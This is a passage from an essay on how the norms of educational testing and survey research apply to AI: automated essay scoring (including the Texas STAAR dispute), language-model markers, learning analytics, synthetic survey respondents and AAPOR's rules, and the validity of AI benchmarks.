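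The usual measure of agreement is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones, because it squares the difference between the two marks. Let *D* be the sum of the squared differences for all essays, and *D₀* the sum one would expect if the engine gave out the same marks at random. Then

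*κ = 1 − D / D₀*

The table shows an invented case in which a person and an engine each mark 100 essays from 1 to 3.

| | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Person gives 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Person gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The two marks differ by one point for 20 essays and never by two, so *D* is 20. If the engine assigned its marks at random, it would give a 2 to half, or ten, of the 20 essays that the person gave a 1. The same calculation for every pair of marks gives 50 essays with a one-point difference and 12 with a two-point difference. *D₀* is therefore 50 × 1 + 12 × 4 = 98, and kappa is 1 − 20/98, or about 0.80. The person's marks and the engine's both average 2.1. If the kappa between two human markers is 0.85, the engine passes all three thresholds.

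### Marks for length

Suppose the engine only counts words, giving a 1 to essays of fewer than 150 words, a 2 to essays of 150 to 300, and a 3 to anything longer. Good writers often write more in the time allowed, so this engine could produce exactly the same table, and nobody could tell from the kappa of 0.80 that it only counts words. A student could gain a mark by padding her essay, or lose one by making the same argument in half the space.

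Real engines use many more features, and some have defences against padding. The Texas engine gives a zero to any answer that is mostly the same text repeated, and to any essay of fewer than nine words. In spring 2024, almost 10% of essays by third-graders (aged about eight or nine) were that short. The nine-word rule is at least public, so teachers can warn pupils about it. A bias towards length that a model has learned from human marks is much harder to find. Testers could look for it by padding some essays and marking them again, or by comparing the engine's scores with a different measure of writing, such as coursework. Such a comparison falls under the third kind of evidence that Williamson and colleagues asked for.

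Kappa can also be a poor guide to how well an engine predicts human marks. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS describe a test question for which kappa was 0.86 and the engine's and human markers' average scores were almost identical. Yet the engine predicted an answer's "true score", meaning the average mark it would get from a very large number of human markers, with only 25% less error than giving every answer the average mark. The ETS researchers were correcting a statistic favoured by their own profession, but their alternative still takes human marks as the standard, so it would not expose a fault that the markers share. Researchers for NAP, Australia's national school testing programme, make the related criticism that much of the debate over automated scoring takes place without a clear definition of the writing ability the test is supposed to measure.

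The Texas engine did well by the usual thresholds. In a random sample of essays, its kappa with the final human scores was between 0.81 and 0.92. When scoring the ideas in the tenth-grade essay, two human markers agreed 60% of the time. Each of the engine's two models agreed with a human marker slightly more often.

However, Cambium Assessment both built the engine and wrote this evaluation. Its report compares the engine with human markers in detail, including for different groups of students, but doesn't compare the scores with any independent measure of writing. So even within the testing profession, evaluators with a framework that calls for five kinds of evidence can end up using only the parts that are easiest to calculate.

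### The dispute over Texas scores

Several Texas school districts distrusted the scoring engine and went to court, partly because so many essays had received zeros. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district asked the state to have people rescore 5,420 tests in 2025. Scores rose on 35% of those tests, and on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests. Seven students at one high school turned out to have passed an English test they had been marked as failing, so some no longer had to take a remedial class.

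These figures come from a lopsided sample, so they are less damning than they sound. Districts tend to submit the tests most likely to gain marks, because they pay $50 for each one that doesn't, and the state never lowers a score on review. The court ruled for the state in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that a rescore can show that a computer and a person disagreed, but not which was right. That is true of a single essay, but with thousands of them the state could check whether the engine is usually too harsh by having several people mark a random sample without seeing the earlier scores.

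The dispute has since grown. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports state figures for spring 2026, when Texas received 64,489 requests and raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had produced 58% of the raised scores and people the other 42%. But people mark only about a quarter of all answers, so their scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This makes it difficult to blame the computer for most of the problem, though it doesn't prove that people mark worse, since the computer passes many of the hardest answers to them.

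Some of the trouble comes from how the state uses the scores. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of a small district in West Texas, complained that they feed into official school grades that make no allowance for error. The *Standards* call for evidence for each use of a test. A score precise enough to describe a large school may be too rough to decide whether one student takes a remedial class, and this applies to human marking as much as to machine marking.

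The state has also resisted calling the engine AI. It told The Austin Chronicle that the technology is "not 'AI' such as ChatGPT", and it describes the engine as a narrow tool that imitates human marking. In effect, the state took the view that the engine inherits the norms of social measurement. This helped the state because it could then defend the engine in court with experts on testing.

### Language models as markers

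An engine like the one in Texas needs a large set of marked answers to each question, whereas a large language model can mark an essay from written instructions alone. A university can therefore start using a language model without collecting marked essays or hiring anyone who knows about testing, which makes it easier to skip validation.

*AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of essay marking by AI models. A team led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays that undergraduates at three British universities had submitted between 2022 and 2025. The models put only about half of the essays in the same degree class as the examiners had. The team tried giving the models more specific marking criteria, telling them what spread of marks to expect, and making them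 give reasons before each mark, but accuracy stayed between 35% and 65%.

The models tended not to give extreme marks. Essays that examiners had given 75, a first-class mark, got a few marks less on average, and those given 50 got a few more. Longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences tended to score higher. This could partly be because good essays are often longer, but the team concluded that the models gave too much weight to form and too little to the argument.

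When the team resubmitted the same essay, the models gave it almost the same mark, so a university that tested only reliability would have been satisfied with them. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, point out that reliable marks need not be valid. Their company uses AI to judge writing, so at least some sellers of AI marking do consider validity.

A model's matching the examiners half of the time is hard to judge without knowing how often a second examiner would match the first. Newer models may do better. The team recommends that people decide all final grades and use AI as a check on the examiner's marking, for example to flag essays where its mark is very different from the examiner's.

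Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports an apparently different result, that AI is generous overall. The two findings are compatible, because a model that pulls every mark towards the middle will seem generous if most of the essays are weak. Researchers still mostly judge these models by how closely they agree with people. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of such studies, also uses this standard, but acknowledges that human markers often disagree with one another.

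That choice of standard matters most when judging whether a marker is fair to different groups. The Texas developers compared the engine with human markers separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, poorer students, and students still learning English. On the essays, the engine met the thresholds for every group. But an engine that closely matches human markers' scores will meet the thresholds even if those markers undervalue some students' writing.

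A program can agree closely with human markers without using the essays at all. In *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), a program given only the students' demographic characteristics predicted the human scores for one essay question with a kappa of 0.81, above the 0.70 threshold. The paper treats this as a sign of bias that an automated marker could perpetuate. Some of the agreement may reflect real differences in writing, for instance if poorer students had received worse teaching. A comparison with human scores can't separate these explanations, so someone has to examine the human marking itself.

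### Learning analytics

Learning analytics is the analysis of the data students leave behind in educational software, such as logins, video views and quiz attempts. A college might use it to find students who are likely to fail. If its records show that students who log in often tend to pass, its model may flag a student who downloads all her reading on Monday and studies offline for the rest of the week. The model could predict most students' results correctly and still be a bad measure of how hard any of them is working.

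Mussgnug writes that the field began to present itself as a discipline distinct from educational science in the early 2010s, and suspects that the newer name "educational AI" is partly a rebranding. Critics urged its members to validate their measures, and a growing number did, but often in the narrow, statistical form that he thinks serves partly to make a field look legitimate.

In his account, they tended to neglect what counts as learning and how much it depends on the classroom and the individual student. They also neglected teaching norms that no validity test covers, such as respect for students' autonomy and teachers' discretion. A model can be statistically sound even if a school uses it to keep students under constant surveillance.

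The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron, whom Mussgnug cites, criticized in 2016 how psychologists validate well-being questionnaires. They consider construct validation defensible in principle because it is meant to balance many kinds of evidence, but they argue that in practice researchers concentrate on correlations and avoid theory. For example, a new questionnaire may agree closely with several old ones even though all of them give a high score to someone who is satisfied only because she has learned to expect very little. Whether she is doing well depends partly on values, so researchers can't settle it with another correlation.

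This criticism supports Mussgnug's complaint about narrow validation but undermines his explanation. Construct validation comes from psychology, so the psychologists who reduced it to correlations had not borrowed it from another field. The Texas evaluation suggests that educational testers can narrow it in the same way. The evidence in that case certainly helped make the engine look legitimate, since the judge relied on experts who vouched for its validity and reliability.

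Learning analytics researchers had already made some of Mussgnug's points. In 2015 George Siemens, whom Mussgnug cites for the field's claim to be a discipline, reminded colleagues in the title of an article with Dragan Gašević and Shane Dawson that learning analytics "are about learning". They argued that the computational work must fit into existing educational research, which is close to the inheritance view. In 2017 Rebecca Ferguson and Doug Clow looked for evidence that learning analytics improves learning and found surprisingly little. Philip Winne, an educational psychologist, wrote in 2020 about the construct validity of such data and the consequences of using them. So some leading members of the field did not regard the norms of education as optional, but their reminders suggest that not all their colleagues agreed.

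Mussgnug's evidence about ordinary practice is weaker. He quotes the sociologist Neil Selwyn on the tendency to mistake data for what they represent, but the quoted sentence is about "laypeople", not developers. He also cites a study that treated a comparison with recorded data as a guarantee of accuracy, but it dates from 2006, before learning analytics was presented as a discipline, and it concerned enrolment. A college can reasonably check its predictions of who will enrol against enrolment records, because enrolment is what it wants to predict. A count of how many studies in the field tested their measures, and for which kinds of validity, would be much better evidence, but Mussgnug doesn't offer one.

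The testing organizations have still achieved more with their norms. They agreed on thresholds, published detailed results and found faults in their own statistics, and Texas families can ask for a person to review a scored essay. These practices let outsiders dispute particular numbers with the state, but they did not ensure that anyone checked whether the scores measured good writing.

### Why a testing company wrote principles for AI

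In April 2025 ETS published its principles for using AI. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, groups them under fairness, privacy and security, transparency and accountability, educational impact, and continuous improvement. He writes that they are "not unique to AI" and reflect values that have guided educational measurement for decades. He is mostly right, as the origins of some of the detailed advice show.

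| Advice | Where it comes from | New to testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw only conclusions that are valid for the intended use | The testing *Standards* | No |
| Decide which ability to assess before choosing the method | Samuel Messick's work on testing | No |
| Check whether equally able people from different groups get the same results | Differential item functioning, and later machine learning | No, but with added methods |
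| Disclose how the system works and where it is unreliable | The technical manuals that the *Standards* require | Partly, since it now covers training data and models |
| Make sure an explanation matches how the system really reached its score | Research on explainable AI | Mostly |
| Build in protection against hackers from the start | American government advice on cybersecurity | Mostly |
| Train models without gathering everyone's raw data in one place | Machine learning | Yes, though the duty of confidentiality is old |
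| Provide a "stop button" for harmful behaviour | International guidelines on AI ethics | Yes |

The new advice mostly covers things older tests could not do. An engine that only produces scores hardly needs a stop button, because examiners can withhold the results. But ETS also has in mind tests in which a chatbot talks with the student, where a person may have to intervene immediately.

The rule about explanations is also useful for ordinary essay scoring. In Johnson's example, a system is described as scoring answers by their keywords when it also uses spelling, grammar and length. Anyone who applied the rule to the word-counting engine would have to say that it counts words, and a teacher would see the problem immediately, even if the engine's kappa were high.

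Johnson's reasons for a separate document include an urgent need for guidance, especially about generative AI, which can produce unexpected content, and the hope that AI developers outside ETS will use the document. Such developers are unlikely to start with a book of testing standards. ETS may also have commercial reasons, since a school considering an AI product will probably ask for the company's policy on AI. ETS could instead have treated the subject as a part of testing, as ACT (2021), another American testing body, had done in a technical brief on standards for automated scoring.

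By Mussgnug's reasoning, a testing company that publishes AI principles may encourage the idea that AI is a separate domain. Johnson largely avoids this by telling readers to follow the 2014 *Standards* on validity and presenting his own advice as an addition. The greater risk is that some developers will read only the principles. They would know to set acceptable levels of accuracy, reliability and fairness for their engines, but they would have to consult the technical literature on scoring to learn what levels testers accept and what other evidence testers expect.

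## Language models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers and companies now use large language models to answer survey questions in place of people. They describe a person to the model, perhaps a 58-year-old married Hispanic woman with a high school diploma who usually votes Republican, ask how she feels about immigrants, and treat the reply as data. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a file that looks like survey results. People call the output silicon samples or synthetic respondents, or digital twins if each description is based on a particular real person.

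Replacing survey respondents with a language model is another case of predictive reframing, because a pollster wants to know what people think and the model predicts what they would tell an interviewer. Generated answers are cheap, and real ones are getting harder to collect. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

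### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They argued that GPT-3 had absorbed many different sets of attitudes from its training text, and that the right description could bring out those of a particular group. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model's answers match those among real people.

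People who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so the team took its descriptions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large national survey. The calculation is:

*P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)*

Here *P(V)* is the share of voters who choose the Republican, *P(B)* is the share of voters with a certain background, and *P(V | B)* is the share of those voters who choose the Republican. *P(B)* comes from the survey and *P(V | B)* comes from the model. If the model is wrong about how some group votes, even a perfect set of backgrounds won't correct the error.

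GPT-3's Republican share for 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. For 2016 the figures were 43.2% and 47.7%. The error was largest for 2020, after the training text ended, when GPT-3's share was 47.2% and the respondents' was 41.2%. GPT-3 chose the same candidate as the matching person 85% to 89% of the time. But the descriptions included people's party and ideology, which are nearly enough to predict how strong partisans vote. Agreement was 97% for them, and only 53% for pure independents in 2020, little better than chance. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy with that of looking up how people with the same characteristics usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) builds a benchmark around that comparison.

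Argyle and colleagues mainly recommended silicon samples for trying out questions and hypotheses before an expensive survey, though they also mentioned using them "in the absence of human data".

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave the idea a harder test in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* They gave ChatGPT 3.5 the characteristics of 7,530 ANES respondents and generated about 30 sets of answers for each person. The questions asked how warmly the person felt, from 0 to 100, towards groups such as Muslims or the Democratic Party.

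The model ranked the groups in nearly the right order, and every average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, though this is a lenient test because a standard deviation here is roughly 20 points. The answers also varied too little, especially about racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were more hostile to the other side than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points. When Bisbee and colleagues estimated how feelings depend on characteristics such as age and income, 48% of the results differed significantly from those in the human data. In about a third of those cases, the relationship ran in the opposite direction.

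The lack of variation makes silicon samples risky even for planning a study. Based on the human data, a researcher would need 129 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. The estimate from ChatGPT's responses is only 16, which would probably be too few to detect it.

The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Changing "You are" to "I am" in the description reduced the exaggerated hostility but made the answers less accurate overall. The same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Prompts that had produced an answer of 20 in April produced an average of about 34 in July. Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test because the model's training text covers American politics unusually well.

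### Newer models and digital twins

Some later results are better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model replies in free text and software converts the reply to a rating. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by how likely people were to buy them about 90% as reliably as people who answer the same survey twice. A company choosing which of ten toothpastes to test on real customers could reasonably use this method.

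Digital twins have also had encouraging results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), though critical of them, reports on twins of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the answers the developers had held back, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

A model can be right about most individuals and still be badly wrong about the public. If 72% of a town's residents like their mayor, a model that answers "yes" for everyone is right about 72% of them but puts the mayor's support at 100%. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) therefore argues against making individual accuracy the main criterion when the aim is to describe a population.

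This error seems to occur in practice. The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the error for Donald Trump's approval rating was about 4 percentage points overall but more than 10 within subgroups, and the models did badly on unfamiliar questions.

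Pew conducts surveys of people and Verasight sells them, so both have some stake in these findings. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also found that answers from a newer model, GPT 5.4, differed meaningfully from those of a human sample.

### The rules of survey research

Survey researchers have long-standing rules for deciding whether to believe a result. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) illustrates these rules with two response rates. In August 2026, Pew invited 5,602 members of a randomly selected panel and 5,166 answered, a rate of 92%. The rate was 3% when Pew also counted everyone who had refused to join the panel or dropped out.

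Researchers organize such problems under *total survey error*, a framework that lists the ways a result can go wrong, from missing part of the population to processing the answers incorrectly. The table applies the main rules to generated answers.

| Rule | In a survey of people | With generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population | State whom the results describe | Applies to the descriptions, but the training text has no defined population |
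| Know how people entered the sample | Give each person a known chance of selection | Has nothing to apply to, since nobody selected anyone |
| Account for refusals | Report the response rate and adjust for it | Applies only to the survey that supplied the descriptions |
| Check the questions | Make sure people understand them as intended | Becomes a check that the model answers as people would |
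| Account for processing | Report how researchers coded and weighted answers | Covers almost the whole method |
| Disclose the method | Publish the questions, dates and sample | Carries over, with the model and prompt added |
| Validate the results | Compare them with independent evidence | Carries over, and requires real people |
| Obtain consent | Let people refuse or withdraw | Has nobody to protect, unless a description comes from a real person |

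Disclosure matters more when a language model replaces respondents, because it is so easy to rerun the survey with different choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that every user has to make: the model, its setting for randomness or reasoning effort, how much to tell it about each person, and how to get an answer on a scale. A pollster could run dozens of combinations in an afternoon and publish the one a client likes. Pollsters can also manipulate the wording of an ordinary survey, but they have to pay for each attempt.

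Some questions of consent remain. A woman who answers 500 questions for a study has not obviously agreed to let a digital twin answer the 501st. The joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the market research association ESOMAR (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025) already requires researchers who reuse personal data to make sure that the new use fits the purpose of the original collection.

### Ten thousand answers and a margin of one point

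Suppose 42% of a city's adults support a new tram line, and a pollster interviews 1,000 of them at random. The usual margin of error is:

*m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

Here *p* is the share who say yes and *n* is the number of people. For 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 points. Because the pollster selects people at random, about 95% of repeated samples of that size would give a result within 3 points of the true 42%.

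Another firm generates 10,000 answers with a model that overstates support for trams, and half the answers are yes. The formula gives a margin of error of 1 point, so the firm reports that support is 50%, plus or minus 1, which is 8 points too high.

| Source | Result, on average | Nominal margin | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people chosen at random | 42% | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
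| 1,000 generated answers | 50% | 3.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 10,000 generated answers | 50% | 1.0 point | 8.0 points |
| 1,000,000 generated answers | 50% | 0.1 points | 8.0 points |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared random error. Generating more answers reduces the random error but not the bias. A random sample of 38 people would be about as accurate as the 10,000 generated answers.

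The firm's margin of 1 point is roughly how far the result might move if the firm ran the same model on the same descriptions again, because the model chooses words partly at random. It measures uncertainty about the model's average answer on trams, and the firm can make it as small as it likes without learning anything more about the city.

Even that interpretation assumes that the answers behave like separate random draws, and they may not. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the whole distribution in a single call, the model correctly gave 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. If a pollster put the 200 identical answers into the formula, the margin of error would be zero.

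Surveys of people can be biased too. A margin of sampling error does not cover the bias that can arise when most people refuse to take part, and many online panels consist of volunteers rather than a random sample. The survey profession's rule for those panels also fits generated answers well. Researchers may report a measure of precision only if they define it, explain the statistical model behind it and say how they validated its assumptions. A firm could meet that requirement only with evidence of how far the language model's answers differ from people's.

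### What the professional bodies decided

That rule about precision appears in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. AAPOR's members amended the Code in June 2026, largely because of AI. It now defines participants and respondents as human beings. Researchers must identify any cases they created with AI, explain how they generated them, and report whether and how people checked the output. They must also report the number of human responses, which would be zero for the firm with 10,000 opinions about trams. They should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created through AI.

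AAPOR's members seem to have worked out the vocabulary as they went. The March 2026 draft of AAPOR's Code referred to "synthetic samples". In May an AAPOR task force explained why it preferred "synthetic responses", and the final version of the Code used that term. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) point out that generating answers is not sampling. They consider removing human respondents "basically outside the bounds" of total survey error. They accept generated answers for finding faults in a questionnaire before people see it, but call the risks of replacing people "profound".

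ICC/ESOMAR's code is more permissive and does not reserve the word "survey" for research with people. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas, and how much human oversight was involved. When they publish findings, they must disclose whether such data played a significant role. The code may be more permissive because of the work its members do. A company choosing a shampoo bottle can decide for itself how much error to accept, whereas a published poll can influence people who had no say in how it was done.

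Neither organization can stop an outsider from publishing a synthetic poll, so limiting its spread also depends on the people who share polls. In August 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organization that had invented polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, a political candidate and some poll aggregators had shared the numbers. FiftyPlusOne says in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that it will exclude any poll with AI-generated respondents from its collection.

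### Correcting the model with real interviews

A firm does not have to choose between people and a model. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, review methods that use people's answers to correct the model's. In the simplest version, the firm generates answers for a large number of descriptions that represent the city, interviews a small random sample of people, and generates an answer for each of those people too. It then calculates:

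*estimate = model's average for everyone + average of (person's answer − model's answer) for the people interviewed*

Suppose the model predicts 50% support for the tram across 10,000 descriptions. Among 500 people interviewed, 43% support it, but the model had predicted 51% for those same people. The corrected estimate is 50 + (43 − 51) = 42%.

The gain depends on how often the model is right about individuals. With interviews alone, the margin would be 4.3 points.

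| Share of people the model gets wrong | Margin after correction | Interviews that would give the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 points | About 1,150 |
| 20% | 4.0 points | About 600 |
| 30% | 4.8 points | About 400 |

A good model can improve the result as much as hundreds of extra interviews would. A poor one makes the result worse than using the interviews alone, unless the firm gives the model's answers less weight. The margin of error has its usual meaning again because it depends on a random sample of people. The gain in practice may be small, since economists in Togo who combined phone-based predictions with new survey data got results similar to those from the survey alone.

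The correction can also hide errors within groups. If the model overstates young people's support for trams by 8 points and understates old people's by 8, the overall average may be nearly right and need little correction. Hou and Wang warn about errors that cancel out like this. To correct each group separately, the firm would have to interview enough people in each, which would reduce the saving.

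Evidence that supports one use of synthetic respondents may not support another. Hou and Wang reanalysed two sets of experiments and found that GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes 68.4% of the time in one and 52.9% in the other. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) therefore examines what human evidence about the specific target would justify trusting a synthetic panel, and when a company should correct the panel or abandon it.

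### A new kind of imputation?

One can argue that none of this needs new norms, because statisticians have long filled in answers for people they never interviewed. *Imputation* replaces a missing answer with an estimate based on the answers people did give. Pollsters also estimate opinion in small groups by fitting a statistical model to a national survey, then weighting its predictions by how many people of each kind the group contains. Argyle and colleagues' formula has the same structure as the weighting step. On this view, a language model is another way to estimate *P(V | B)*, and the firm should justify it like any other statistical model.

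This is convincing when the purpose is a forecast. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasts of something that hasn't happened yet from measurements of something that exists now. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, and the ballot count will show whether the prediction was right. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. The difference is small enough that a better model might be more accurate than the polling averages next time, and there would be nothing improper about using it.

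Survey estimates on most policy questions can never be checked against a vote count. Rothschild and colleagues also point out that an ordinary imputation model learns from the survey at hand and relies on stated assumptions, whereas a language model may go beyond any human data in ways nobody can inspect. They think the risk grows when researchers use a language model to fill in answers for groups with few or no real respondents. Good imputation practice would already discourage this, so the comparison supports the view that AI inherits the norms of social measurement, but it offers little support for selling fully synthetic polls.

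### Who may speak for a group

The argument for new norms is strongest when someone uses generated answers to say what a group wants. Rothschild and colleagues expect that models will generally be least accurate at simulating the groups that are most expensive to reach. A campaign is therefore most tempted to simulate the people it is most likely to misrepresent. Bisbee and colleagues found that generated answers for Black Republicans were unusually extreme. A politician who relied on those answers would get a caricature of Black Republicans, who would have had no chance to refuse the interview or give an unexpected answer.

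This objection would apply even to a more accurate model. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast about simulated focus groups, the presenter describes the promise of getting into voters' heads "without ever talking to a single voter". People who answer a survey have some influence over what politicians hear, and they can change their minds after the model's training cutoff. The polling firm Verian similarly argues that democratic legitimacy requires real voices. But politicians have always claimed to know what silent groups think, often on worse evidence than a language model could give them, and a simulation is more dangerous than those claims mainly because people can mistake it for a measurement.

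In survey research, AAPOR's Code already lets a parent, guardian or other proxy provide information for someone who cannot consent. A mother who answers for her child knows him and is usually responsible for him, but a model given a list of demographic characteristics has neither relationship to the people whose answers it simulates. The rule was also not meant to cover groups of adults who could answer for themselves.

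Before language models, nobody had to specify that a respondent must be a person. The uncertainty about what counts as a respondent is close to what Moor called a conceptual muddle, and pollsters dealt with it by amending their own code. Their existing rules could also partly protect groups. Researchers must disclose, within 30 days of a request, how many respondents an estimate for a subgroup is based on. If AAPOR required them to publish the number of human respondents immediately, anyone who read that Black Republicans oppose the tram could see whether the pollster had asked any Black Republicans.

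## Testing AI models with methods made for people

In the cases so far, AI was used to measure people or stand in for them, but this section is about how people measure AI. A pollster who wants to use a language model's answers has to find out how good the model is, and so does a hospital that wants one to answer patients' questions. People usually test models with a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

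*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded researchers who promised to solve problems such as translation within a few years and then didn't. In the late 1980s it began to judge progress by how well programs did on shared tasks, using data the programs had not seen. A later benchmark, MNIST, asks a program to identify handwritten digits, and the best programs get about 99.87% right. That score is close to what a post office needs to know if it wants a machine to read postcodes.

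Developers now also use benchmarks to support claims that a model can reason, treats people fairly or makes good moral decisions. Reasoning, fairness and moral competence are constructs, like poverty or writing ability, so a list of right and wrong answers doesn't by itself measure them.

### What a score supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the problem in a short formula:

*M ∧ A → I*

*M* is the measured score, *A* is a set of assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The score implies the conclusion only when combined with the assumptions, and bolder conclusions generally need more assumptions. The table puts their main examples in plain words.

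| Conclusion about a model | What else has to be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It will do as well on new examples of the same kind | Nobody used the test data to build it, and the test is a large enough random sample | Developers reuse a test for years and adapt their models to it |
| It will do as well on similar benchmarks | Its performance holds up with other data and scoring rules | Image models did about 11% to 14% worse on a recreated test |
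| It is good at the task in general | The questions, data and scoring represent the task | In one image benchmark, 120 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog |
| It will be useful in practice | The scoring reflects what mistakes cost the user | A weather model can score well with blurred long-range forecasts |
| Nobody could predict any better | Researchers tried varied models and measured everything relevant | Poor predictions of young people's lives may only reflect missing data |

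The image benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers cut the error rate on it from 28.2% to 3.57%. The scoring was rather generous, because a model could make five guesses and needed only one to be right. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct.

When other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, all the models did worse, but the better ones mostly stayed ahead. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet could show which models were better at classifying images, but not how often a model would be wrong on other images. A leaderboard's ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two methods, but it is a poor source for a hospital that wants to know how many X-rays a model will misread.

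### Deciding what to measure

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) think the trouble often starts before anyone writes a test question. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, they adapt a procedure from political science. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans people. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by demeaning text.
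2. Narrow it to an explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The company might choose to cover women, people over 40 and disabled people, and to count phrases that liken a group to animals, objects or a disease.
3. Build the instruments. Someone has to write instructions for the people who will count the phrases, choose and train those people, and decide how to combine the counts.
4. Apply the instruments to a sample of the chatbot's output.
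5. Question the results, using the kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach had set out in 2021, and go back to an earlier step if necessary. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

Separating the second step from the third lets people who can't program take part in the argument about what counts as demeaning. Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often skip the second step. Benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, for example, start from different ideas of what it is. MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind, and FrontierMath with an interest in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some benchmarks score only the final answer, while others score the steps of the solution. Two benchmarks could therefore rank the same two models differently without either being wrong.

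Jacobs and Wallach are among the authors, and their position has moved a little towards Mussgnug's. In 2021 they proposed bringing methods from social measurement into computer science. Now they call the measurement of AI a "(new) type of social science", which would make it part of the field whose norms they recommend. But they reassure busy developers that "you don't have to talk to social scientists" to use the procedure, though they think doing so is probably a good idea when much depends on the result. Mussgnug could fairly cite this as an example of adopting a method without the practice around it.

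### How often developers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) counted how often benchmark makers take such steps. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
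| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people.

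The lack of statistics matters because a small difference between two models' scores can be due to chance. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and one gets 85% right and the other 82%. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference, so the 3-point lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question can narrow that margin.

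Mussgnug gives no such count for learning analytics, and this one supports his complaint better than most of his own evidence. But more than half of the benchmark makers did offer some evidence of validity, though sometimes only an argument that the tasks were realistic. The count is also approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses newer benchmarks and many that companies release themselves.

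### A question that means something else to a model

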